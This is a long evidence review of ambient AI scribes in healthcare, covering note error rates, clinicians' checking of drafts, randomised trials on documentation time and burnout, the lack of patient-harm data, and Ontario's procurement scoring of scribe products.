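At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes for them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the project team asked each physician to assess 20 drafts over two days. Most assessed fewer, despite repeated reminders, so the results cover 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total.

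The physicians looked for four kinds of error and rated how severe each would be if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk).

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have put in | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination: something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion: something from the visit that the scribe included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
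| Bias: wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Some drafts had more than one error. At least one error rated above 0 appeared in 114 drafts (32%), and at least one rated 4 or 5 appeared in 19 (5.3%). One of these errors was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Others were a false record of diabetes and the omission of a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

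If the 356 drafts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a serious error would be 3.4% to 8.2%, or about 260 to 620 of all 7,545 drafts. But the physicians were early adopters, and most of them skipped some of their assessments. The measured rate could be too low if doctors running late skipped the longest and messiest visits, or too high if doctors made time to report drafts because they were bad.

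Physicians who rate their own notes know what plan they intended, which an outside reviewer has to guess, but they can report only the omissions they remember. Half of the assessments took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after it. A physician who had forgotten that a patient mentioned fatigue would mark the draft as complete. The survey could also overcount omissions, because it asked about anything the physician would have included, and that could cover examination findings nobody said aloud.

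The 18% rate for omissions is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found at least one omission, but the two figures were measured too differently for their agreement to be very reassuring. The 18% depends on doctors' memories of real visits, whereas the 15.4% depends on AI models that compared notes with transcripts of acted visits and rejected most of the suspected omissions.

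Each severity rating also rests on one doctor's judgement. A false statement that a patient was on methadone, a strong opioid, was rated 3 and the false record of diabetes was rated 4, but another doctor might well have reversed the two ratings.

The results from the ear, nose and throat specialists are particularly hard to interpret. They gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect safety score. Yet in the 21 notes from this specialty with editing data, the doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, so a perfect score did not mean that a draft was ready to sign. They may have been rewriting for style, or adding findings that they did not count as omissions.

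### Accepted drafts and accurate drafts

The Gold Coast hospital service in Australia gave 100 outpatient clinicians an AI scribe for 16 weeks in 2024, and they used it in 7,499 consultations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports in its abstract that clinicians accepted an average of 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. This figure does not measure the share of drafts that needed no changes.

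The team compared 21 drafts with the final notes using ROUGE-1, a score for how many words two texts share. If P is the share of the draft's words that survive in the final note, and R is the share of the final note's words that came from the draft, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A 200-word draft and a 240-word final note with 128 words in common would score 0.58. The average could therefore be 0.58 even if clinicians had changed all 21 drafts. The score also does not measure meaning, so correcting a tenfold dose error would barely affect it.

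The paper includes an example that scored 0.624, slightly above the average. The patient had a history of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause, and the draft plan advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The clinician kept that advice but added that the patient should continue taking amoxicillin daily until surgery. A GP who received the unedited draft might have stopped the amoxicillin.

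Of the 43 clinicians who answered the Gold Coast survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, including false drug allergies, medications and blood pressure readings. This is a percentage of clinicians, not notes, so someone who saw one hallucination in four months counts the same as someone who saw one every day. In the British survey by Blease and colleagues, 32% of GPs who used a scribe said they saw errors often or always, which is also a percentage of clinicians.

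In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii rated 494 drafts, apparently chosen at random from more than 25,600. They gave 86.6% of the drafts 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and 82.5% a 4 or 5 for thoroughness. They rated 40.5% "extremely" accurate, the top mark. If every lower mark means that the clinician found something wrong, 59.5% of drafts had an inaccuracy. If only the bottom two marks do, the figure is 4.7%. The researchers call self-auditing a suboptimal way to judge the notes.

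The Dutch study *Ambient scribe in general practice* was much smaller, with 12 GPs, but it also examined what the notes contained. Observers followed each GP for two days without a scribe and two days with one, covering 535 consultations in total. Most of the GPs said they had to adjust nearly every summary. With the scribe, the part of the note that records the patient's account was 15% longer but contained 20% fewer symptoms (95% confidence interval 8% to 31% fewer). The plan was 57% longer and contained 18% more items.

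The two periods involved different patients, so those seen with the scribe may have mentioned fewer symptoms. But the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for the type of complaint. If the scribe omitted symptoms that patients had mentioned, the GPs did not add them back, despite reviewing the summaries closely. Counting symptoms across hundreds of notes can reveal such omissions even if no one remembers a particular one, but it cannot show which patients were affected.

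### Failures that depend on the visit

As in the simulations, much of what belonged in the notes came from outside the conversation. At the Gold Coast, drafts differed more from the final notes in specialties that rely heavily on a patient's history, such as endocrinology. Clinicians there said they read the old records before the visit and add what matters. One consultant described giving patients only the general outline of a scan result, although their GP would want the precise terms, so even a perfect summary of the conversation would make an inadequate letter.

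The same gap probably explains much of the Dutch GPs' trouble with physical examinations and follow-up visits. The GPs also complained about language switching and consultations with several people, and other sites had similar problems. Clinicians in Hawaii found that the scribe missed context and mistranslated details when visits were not in English, and that these notes needed extensive editing. At Davis, one draft recorded a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

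Speech recognition can also produce errors that no human would make. In a Dutch-language cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor would probably notice either error. The clinic also found a more dangerous error, because it looks plausible, in the draft for a patient who had described having cancer in the past: the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

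Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, coded 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to 200 AI-drafted notes in live use (*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*). Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while changes of terminology featured in only 11.6%, so clinicians were clearly doing more than correcting wording. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg. The percentages are not error rates for the scribes, because the researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited, and some edits add facts that nobody said aloud.

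Live studies have a case-mix problem of their own, because clinicians decide when to switch the scribe on. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an American emergency department where doctors used a scribe in 11.2% of 8,740 eligible encounters, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the encounters in which it was used. The review found that emergency doctors tended to use scribes for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* used the scribe only for the sections of the note they trusted it to write. If doctors avoid using a scribe where they expect it to fail, its error rate in live use will be lower than it would be across all their patients. A hospital that required every doctor to use it for every visit could see more errors from the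 same software.

### What feedback and complaints can show

Some hospitals let doctors report problems as they arise. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, had typed into their scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 encounters and 470 physicians over 16 months. Only 467 encounters (0.93%) had a comment, and the comments came from 55 physicians.

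After removing comments unrelated to safety, the team used software to sort the remaining 390 into groups. Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5%, and included misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear tapering instructions. Another 15.1% were about details of discussions that were missing from the note, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. In 9.5%, the scribe had confused who said what or who was in the room. About a quarter of these "safety-related" comments were about wording, formatting and how the note referred to the patient, so 390 is not a count of dangerous errors.

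The second-largest group, at 17.2%, was about sleep medicine. This group seems to reflect one sleep specialist who left a lot of feedback, so scribes may have no special difficulty with sleep disorders. One physician submitted 151 comments, nearly a third of the total, while 415 submitted none. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians who submitted no comments may still have had concerns, since correcting an error is quicker than correcting and reporting it. They describe their results as signals that problems exist, not measurements of how common those problems are.

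The number of errors physicians report depends heavily on whether they are asked. Davis physicians, who were asked about specific drafts, reported errors in 32% of them. Physicians at the San Francisco hospital, who were left to comment if they chose, reported errors in less than 1% of encounters. Better software is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, so reading the San Francisco figure as an error rate would be badly misleading.

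Patients' complaints have the same limitation but can reveal errors that the doctor missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. The report combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. In several stories, a patient noticed an error that the health professional had missed. In one of these, a summary contained a wrong diagnosis, which the patient recognised because they worked in healthcare.

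*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the cases. One patient was told they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A fourth left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.

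These stories show that such errors can reach patients, but stories from 44 volunteers cannot show how often. People with a bad experience have more reason to write in, which would exaggerate the problem. But errors may also go unreported, because many patients never read their notes and others may not realise that a machine wrote them. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. One person wrote that a letter to their GP was more accurate than some earlier ones.

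The poll is also relevant to whether recording changes what patients say, which cannot be tested with actors. While 48% of people would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, only 28% would be when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. One patient who learned afterwards that a scribe had been running wrote that they would have withheld some of what they told the GP had they known. Most of the 48 patients interviewed for the Dutch study said the scribe did not inhibit them, but people who held something back from their doctor may be less likely to agree to an interview.

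### Does the clinician's check catch the errors?

The patients' stories prove that clinicians' checks sometimes fail, although the usual reply to all these findings is that a clinician checks every draft before signing it. To find out how often the checks fail, researchers need to know which errors were in the draft, and the simplest way is to plant them.

Biro, who led the MedStar test of two scribes, also led an experiment of this kind, but with replies to patients' messages rather than notes. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 simulated messages that came with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that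 all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

A miss rate of 65% to 75% is higher than the 60% assumed for the busy clinic in the earlier worked example of how an error leads to harm, but it may not apply to scribes. A doctor who has just seen a patient should find it easier to notice an invented symptom than one who is answering a message. However, a clinic note is usually longer than a message, and in a real clinic there may be another patient waiting. The experiment was also a small simulation and shares the weaknesses of others. If 14 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 46% to 88%. Even a 46% miss rate would make checking an unreliable safeguard, and it is much worse than the results for dictated notes cited in *For the record*, where checking removed most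 of the significant errors.

Editing a draft does not necessarily make it safer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients and drafts a note for a doctor to approve. In simulated cases, doctors often edited the notes, and many of the edits shortened them. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, though the edits may have improved the notes in ways these measures did not capture.

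Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and scrutinise it too little. *From authoring to editing* argues that a fluent draft encourages quick acceptance, whereas writing a note forces the doctor to think through the case. It raises particular concern about trainees, who have less experience to check a draft against and may gain the most from skipping the check. In one large American study it cites, resident physicians using a scribe saved 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users.

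Two Gold Coast doctors described from experience how an AI scribe's drafts can go unchecked. One said, "I know that busy doctors don't check things", and worried that colleagues would stop checking as they got used to the scribe. The other had found unfamiliar material in a draft, could not remember whether it had been discussed, and ended up "just trusting what it wrote down". The second doctor added that checking everything could take as long as writing the note.

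Hospitals cannot tell from editing records alone whether doctors are checking AI drafts, because an unedited note may be either correct or unread. Clinicians at Davis left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and those in Hawaii reported that 21.1% of the drafts they rated needed no edits. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited and found 28 who rewrote drafts heavily and four who changed almost nothing. The groups did not differ significantly by specialty, so personal habit may matter more than the type of medicine.

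By a rough estimate from the Davis figures, about 60 of the 7,545 notes (0.8%) would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits if physicians left drafts with serious errors unedited as often as other drafts. The true number could be close to zero if physicians read every draft carefully. The estimate excludes notes in which a physician made a minor edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake, but missed a serious error, such as a false diagnosis.

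Swedish data give some indication of whether clinicians edit less as the novelty wears off. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,295 clinicians at a large healthcare provider. The median time between the first and last edit to a note was 93 seconds and did not fall significantly with continued use. The share of notes with any recorded edits was 42.4% in clinicians' first two months and 41.2% afterwards. Some authors work for the company that makes the scribe, although the person who ran the statistics does not.

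This is mildly reassuring, because clinicians who had stopped checking would probably have edited less. But editing time was measured from the first edit, so a doctor who read a draft for two minutes and changed nothing had the same editing time as one who never looked at it. Notes without recorded edits may also have been changed later in the main record system, or thrown away. The Swedish scribe makes clinicians wait for a set review period before they can transfer a note to the record, but this doesn't ensure that they read it.

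### Harm that appears later

The clearest harm in these reports is distress. The Healthwatch contributor with the wrong diagnosis called the experience "very traumatising", even though the record was eventually corrected. None of the live studies or complaints described here links a physical injury to a scribe, but the studies were not designed to find one. The Davis physicians rated what an error could do if it stayed in the note, the Gold Coast and Hawaii teams relied largely on surveys, and the Dutch observers watched each GP use the scribe for only two days.

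Omissions are the hardest errors to connect to an injury. Suppose the Davis physician had not noticed that the draft left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue. Six months later, another doctor finds no earlier mention of either and treats the weight loss as new. If the patient has cancer, the omission may have delayed the diagnosis by months.

By then, the first doctor would probably not remember the conversation, and there might be no recording to check. The company behind the Hawaiian scribe deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and the Swedish scribe does not store audio. Both policies protect patients' privacy, but an investigator with only the signed note could not tell whether the patient had mentioned losing weight.

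## Randomised trials and large comparisons of clinicians

Even if nobody can trace an injury to a particular note, researchers could give some doctors an AI scribe, leave others without one, and count the injuries among each group's patients. Researchers have run several randomised trials of AI scribes and a comparison of more than 8,000 clinicians, but they designed these studies to measure clinicians' time and well-being. They found modest time savings and somewhat more consistent gains in well-being, but did not determine whether patients were safer.

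### What random assignment adds

A before-and-after pilot cannot separate the scribe's effect from anything else that changed while people were using it. Clinicians may volunteer when they are unusually exhausted and then recover anyway, or the clinic may have a quieter month. A randomised trial assigns the scribe by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck at the start and outside influences should affect them equally.

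A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how much a control group can matter. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians given a scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla, but subtracting the control group's improvement leaves 23.

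Even in a randomised trial, physicians know whether they have a scribe, and this can influence how they answer a survey about stress. The results also apply most directly to physicians like those who joined. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the UCLA paper, the team recruited through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, so physicians who dislike new technology may have stayed away.

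### The UCLA trial

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced the time spent writing each note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, but the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the difference could easily be chance. A hospital that saw only Nabla's result might have expected a similar saving from DAX.

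On a 10-to-50 well-being scale covering burnout, stress and the working environment, each scribe group improved by nearly three points more than the control group. Task load fell by 39.9 points out of 400 with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, although the interval for Nabla just included no change. Physicians using DAX felt better without clearly saving time. The well-being results were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

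Physicians in the two scribe groups had 48,349 visits but used the scribe in fewer than a third of them. The trial therefore tested about 15,250 AI-drafted notes, from visits the physicians chose.

In a survey, physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. Each physician had used a scribe for roughly 100 notes, so "occasionally" could mean two bad notes to one person and ten to another. Unlike the physicians at Davis, they did not assess particular drafts, so their answers cannot be converted into an error rate. The similar averages also do not show that the products were equally accurate.

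The trial also recorded one mild adverse event.

### Trials in Wisconsin and at Duke

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the scribe Abridge with 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but at a randomly assigned time. Three groups started at different times over 24 weeks, so those still waiting served as controls for those who had begun. Participants used Abridge for a median of 71% of their notes, far more than the physicians at UCLA used their scribes.

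The trial had two main outcomes. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (P < 0.001). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (P = 0.04), but this was not statistically significant because the team had split the usual 5% threshold between the two outcomes. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% during the trial.

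Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, a result that barely changed when the researchers excluded extreme values. The reduction in work outside scheduled hours, however, was no longer significant once they removed the top 3% of observations, which suggests that a few people's unusual hours produced much of it.

The Wisconsin team used an AI model to score 7,966 of the notes on the PDSQI-9, a rating scale for AI-written clinical summaries. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57. Accuracy scores varied more than scores for any other attribute, so some notes must have scored well below the average. Average scores also do not show how many dangerous errors the notes contained, and Fox and colleagues' companion study found that AI checkers can miss omissions.

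The results are also limited because 98.1% of the patients preferred to speak English. Randomising the practitioners balanced the groups, but it could not show how Abridge performs in clinics where many patients need an interpreter. The researchers could not control software updates either, but they monitored for changes and, as Consultant360 reports, found no drift in performance.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, May 2026) reports a Duke trial in which 160 volunteers tried two products in random order. Product B saved 3.2 more minutes a day on notes than product A (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.9), and clinicians' satisfaction rose more with it. Burnout fell with both products, but no control group worked without a scribe throughout, so that fall is a before-and-after result like those from ordinary pilots, not a randomised comparison.

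*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a smaller 2026 crossover trial in an emergency department, which also compared two scribes with each other. Only 18 participants completed it.

### Five American institutions

The largest comparison was not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not. The clinicians worked at five academic institutions, and at four of them they chose whether to sign up.

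The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much adopters' time changed and subtracted the change among non-adopters over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

The method removes fixed differences between the groups, such as adopters being slower typists from the start. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scribe. Their trends before adoption were mostly similar, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it, because a clinician might have signed up just as their job was about to change.

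For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system (about 3% less; 95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7 minutes) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10% less; 13.7 to 18.3 minutes). They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

Unlike at UCLA, a simple before-and-after study here would probably have understated the scribes' benefit. Non-adopters' documentation time rose by about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours, and part of the benefit for adopters was avoiding that increase.

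Time in the record system fell less than documentation time did, so clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the system. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this work may have included answering messages, following up test results or checking documentation for accuracy. These activities could affect safety very differently, but the study did not measure how clinicians reallocated their time.

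Only 32% of adopters reportedly used the scribe for at least half their visits. That figure may be too low because the calculation includes 452 adopters whose level of use was unknown. Among adopters with usage data, it was 43%.

2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* misreports the saving as 16 minutes per visit, when it was 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. With 20-minute appointments, eight hours would include 24 visits, so the saving would be about 40 seconds per visit. Saving 16 minutes on each visit would total more than six hours, which is impossible because adopters had spent less than three hours on documentation to begin with.

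### Why smaller studies report bigger savings

Small and simulated studies often report time savings several times as large. Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cite a simulation in which editing an AI note took 75 seconds and dictating a note took 125. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an Australian study with no control group, estimates savings of 35.3% to 40.8%. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians who saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment.

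| Study | What the researchers compared | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation cited by Sossong and colleagues | Editing an AI note with dictating one | 39% |
| *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* | Modelled times, based on assumed reading and typing speeds | 35.3% to 40.8% |
| Lukac and colleagues | Logged time per note with a randomised control group | 9.5% for Nabla, 1.7% for DAX |
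| Rotenstein and colleagues | Logged documentation time with that of non-adopters | About 10% |

Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. Editing time in a simulation leaves out logging in, retrieving a lost recording and deciding whether to use the scribe. A model based on typing speed assumes that the clinician would otherwise have typed a similar note from scratch, although many use templates or dictation. The 26.3% reduction in Great Ormond Street's acted consultations was in total appointment time, including paperwork.

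Clinicians' own estimates can be unreliable too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. Their impressions had no overall association with the measured changes. It also describes a study in which clinicians using the DAX scribe saved about 46 seconds of documentation time per patient but did more work in the record system after hours, so measuring only the working day would have overstated the scribe's benefit.

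Results also depend on what the AI scribe is compared with. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaced human scribes with AI could therefore lose physicians' time, even if the same software would save time in a hospital without scribes.

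Partial use may explain some of the difference. UCLA physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, Nabla would have cut writing time in them by about a third, close to the larger estimates in the table. But the same calculation for DAX gives only about 5%, so low use cannot fully explain the difference.

In the JAMA study, clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 9.8 minutes for the other adopters. But making everyone use a scribe more often would not necessarily save more time. People who find a tool helpful are likely to use it more, so the extra saving may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

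Reliance on volunteers is a less convincing explanation for the gap, because the randomised trials used them too. However, it makes all these results less certain to apply to reluctant clinicians. For example, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* studied people at the University of Chicago who had volunteered and completed a live one-hour training session led by the vendor.

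The effects on well-being in the Wisconsin trial did not vary noticeably over time, so there is little sign that novelty inflated the early results. The JAMA study's estimates are most reliable for the first five months. Neither study can show what happens after several years, when clinicians may be better at using the scribe or less careful about checking it.

Combining studies does not necessarily produce a better estimate. Sossong and colleagues cite a pooled reduction in documentation time of 0.72 standard deviations, a measure of how much times vary. The 16-minute reduction in the JAMA study was only about 0.15 standard deviations of adopters' initial documentation time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because clinicians' daily totals and the time spent on single notes vary for different reasons. Pooled estimates can also mix very different kinds of evidence, such as the simulated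 and real-practice studies in Zhao and colleagues' review.

### Burnout across many sites

The largest reported improvements in burnout come from surveys without control groups. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days of using Abridge. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Reynolds reports a 22-point drop in burnout at Mass General Brigham, one of two health systems in a survey study of more than 1,400 clinicians.

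Olson and colleagues enrolled 451 clinicians, but only 272 completed both surveys, and the analysis included 263 of them. If burnout did not change among the 179 who did not complete both surveys, it would have fallen by about eight percentage points overall instead of 13. The study covered six health systems, so one hospital's circumstances are less likely to explain the result, but it still lacked a control group.

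Still, the UCLA and Wisconsin trials give good reason to think some of the improvement is real, though it may have little to do with time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to account fully for the fall in burnout. Clinicians may value being able to look at the patient, or find correcting a draft less tiring than writing a note from scratch.

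### Large studies and patient harm

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the outcomes researchers measured, but no information about those they left out. For example, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* covers a health system that offered scribes to 2,018 physicians, but its outcomes were billing, refused insurance claims and the number of visits.

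| Study | Clinicians | Outcomes | Evidence about patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 | Time per note, burnout, task load, survey on accuracy and safety | One mild adverse event and physicians' impressions of errors |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | Well-being, documentation time, task load, trust in AI, follow-up within two weeks, note quality | Indirect, from note quality and follow-up |
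| Chowdhury and colleagues | 160 | Satisfaction, burnout, documentation time | None |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 | Time in the record system, documentation time, visits, revenue | None |
| Olson and colleagues | 263 analysed | Burnout, task load, attention to patients, after-hours work | None |
| *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* | 2,018 offered a scribe | Billing, refused claims, visits | None |
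| Sanmark and colleagues | 1,295 | Editing behaviour, plus a survey of 177 clinicians | None |

Even the indirect measures are hard to interpret. A patient might return within two weeks because of a mistake or because a careful doctor wanted to see them again. A shorter documentation time could mean less typing or less checking, so a figure of 16 minutes doesn't show whether a clinic is safe.

A trial can have a low risk of bias and measure its main outcomes well, but still reveal very little about injuries. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the risk of bias as low for the UCLA trial, of some concern for the Wisconsin trial, and serious for the six-system survey. It lists the UCLA trial's main outcomes as task load and work exhaustion.

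The UCLA trial is the only one in the table that reports an adverse event. If there were no serious injuries in its roughly 15,250 scribe-assisted visits, the rule of three would give an upper limit on their rate of about 1 in 5,100 visits. This assumes that the visits were independent and that the team would have found every serious injury. A two-month trial would probably miss a cancer diagnosis delayed by a symptom left out of a note.

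The trial was also far too small to compare rates of rare injuries. For two equal groups, the approximate number of visits needed in each is

n = 7.85(p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the scribe, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If documentation errors injured 1 patient in 4,000 without a scribe and 2 in 4,000 with one, a trial would need about 94,000 visits in each group, even if clinicians used the scribe every time.

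At UCLA's level of use, the scribe could affect fewer than a third of the visits in its group. This would shrink the difference between the groups and raise the requirement to about 730,000 visits per group. The trial had about 72,000 visits in total. Even if the researchers had found every injury, they would have had only about a 9% chance of detecting that doubling. Allowing for similarities among each physician's visits would raise the requirement further.

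The trials support the claim that scribes reduce doctors' exhaustion, but they did not test whether this led to fewer injuries. It plausibly could, since UCLA Health links burnout to more medical errors and a less exhausted doctor might make better decisions. That benefit could outweigh the harm from faulty notes.

Some researchers are starting to study outcomes for patients as well as clinicians. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, a trial registry entry, describes a follow-up to a two-month randomised trial of efficiency and burnout. It calls the lack of evidence on patient outcomes a "critical evidence gap". The follow-up focuses on patients' experience of their visits, which is not a measure of injury.

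## What buyers and regulators have accepted as evidence

Health services have bought AI scribes without waiting for trials that measure patient harm. Ontario approved 20 products after testing each on two simulated recordings, and all 20 made mistakes in that test. The NHS relies mainly on documents from suppliers and on checks by the hospitals and practices that use the software. In Great Britain, a scribe that only drafts notes for a clinician to check is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without meeting the requirements of medical device law.

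### Two recordings in Ontario

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, keeps a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals can buy scribes. The arrangement began in April 2025, and these clinicians can also buy from vendors not on the list.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario describes two stages of selection. Vendors first declared that their products met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second stage, each vendor ran the same two recordings through its product and submitted the notes as part of a scored bid. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked the notes.

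Nine of the 20 approved products hallucinated. Some of their notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and some said "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

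The audit's summary chart counts only those six as having incomplete information, so omissions look like the least common problem when they were the most common. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, repeats the lower figure of 30% of products, rather than 85%.

The products could also perform worse than the submitted notes indicate, because vendors produced the notes offline and unobserved. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a product wrote an acceptable note only half the time, five attempts would give it a 97% chance of producing at least one. The auditor raises this as a risk but does not report that any vendor did it.

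### How the products passed

The notes made little difference to who was approved.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
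| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. A presence in Ontario was worth almost eight times as many points as accurate notes. Without its points for accuracy, the average approved vendor would still have had 393. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias and security and full marks on everything else would have scored 407.

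The procurement had two faults. The test was too small to show that any product was safe, since even two perfect notes would have been compatible with serious errors in up to 78% of consultations. Supply Ontario also approved products despite the errors that the test did reveal. A bigger test alone would not have fixed the second fault, because results from 300 recordings would have had just as little effect on the score if they were still worth 20 points out of 530.

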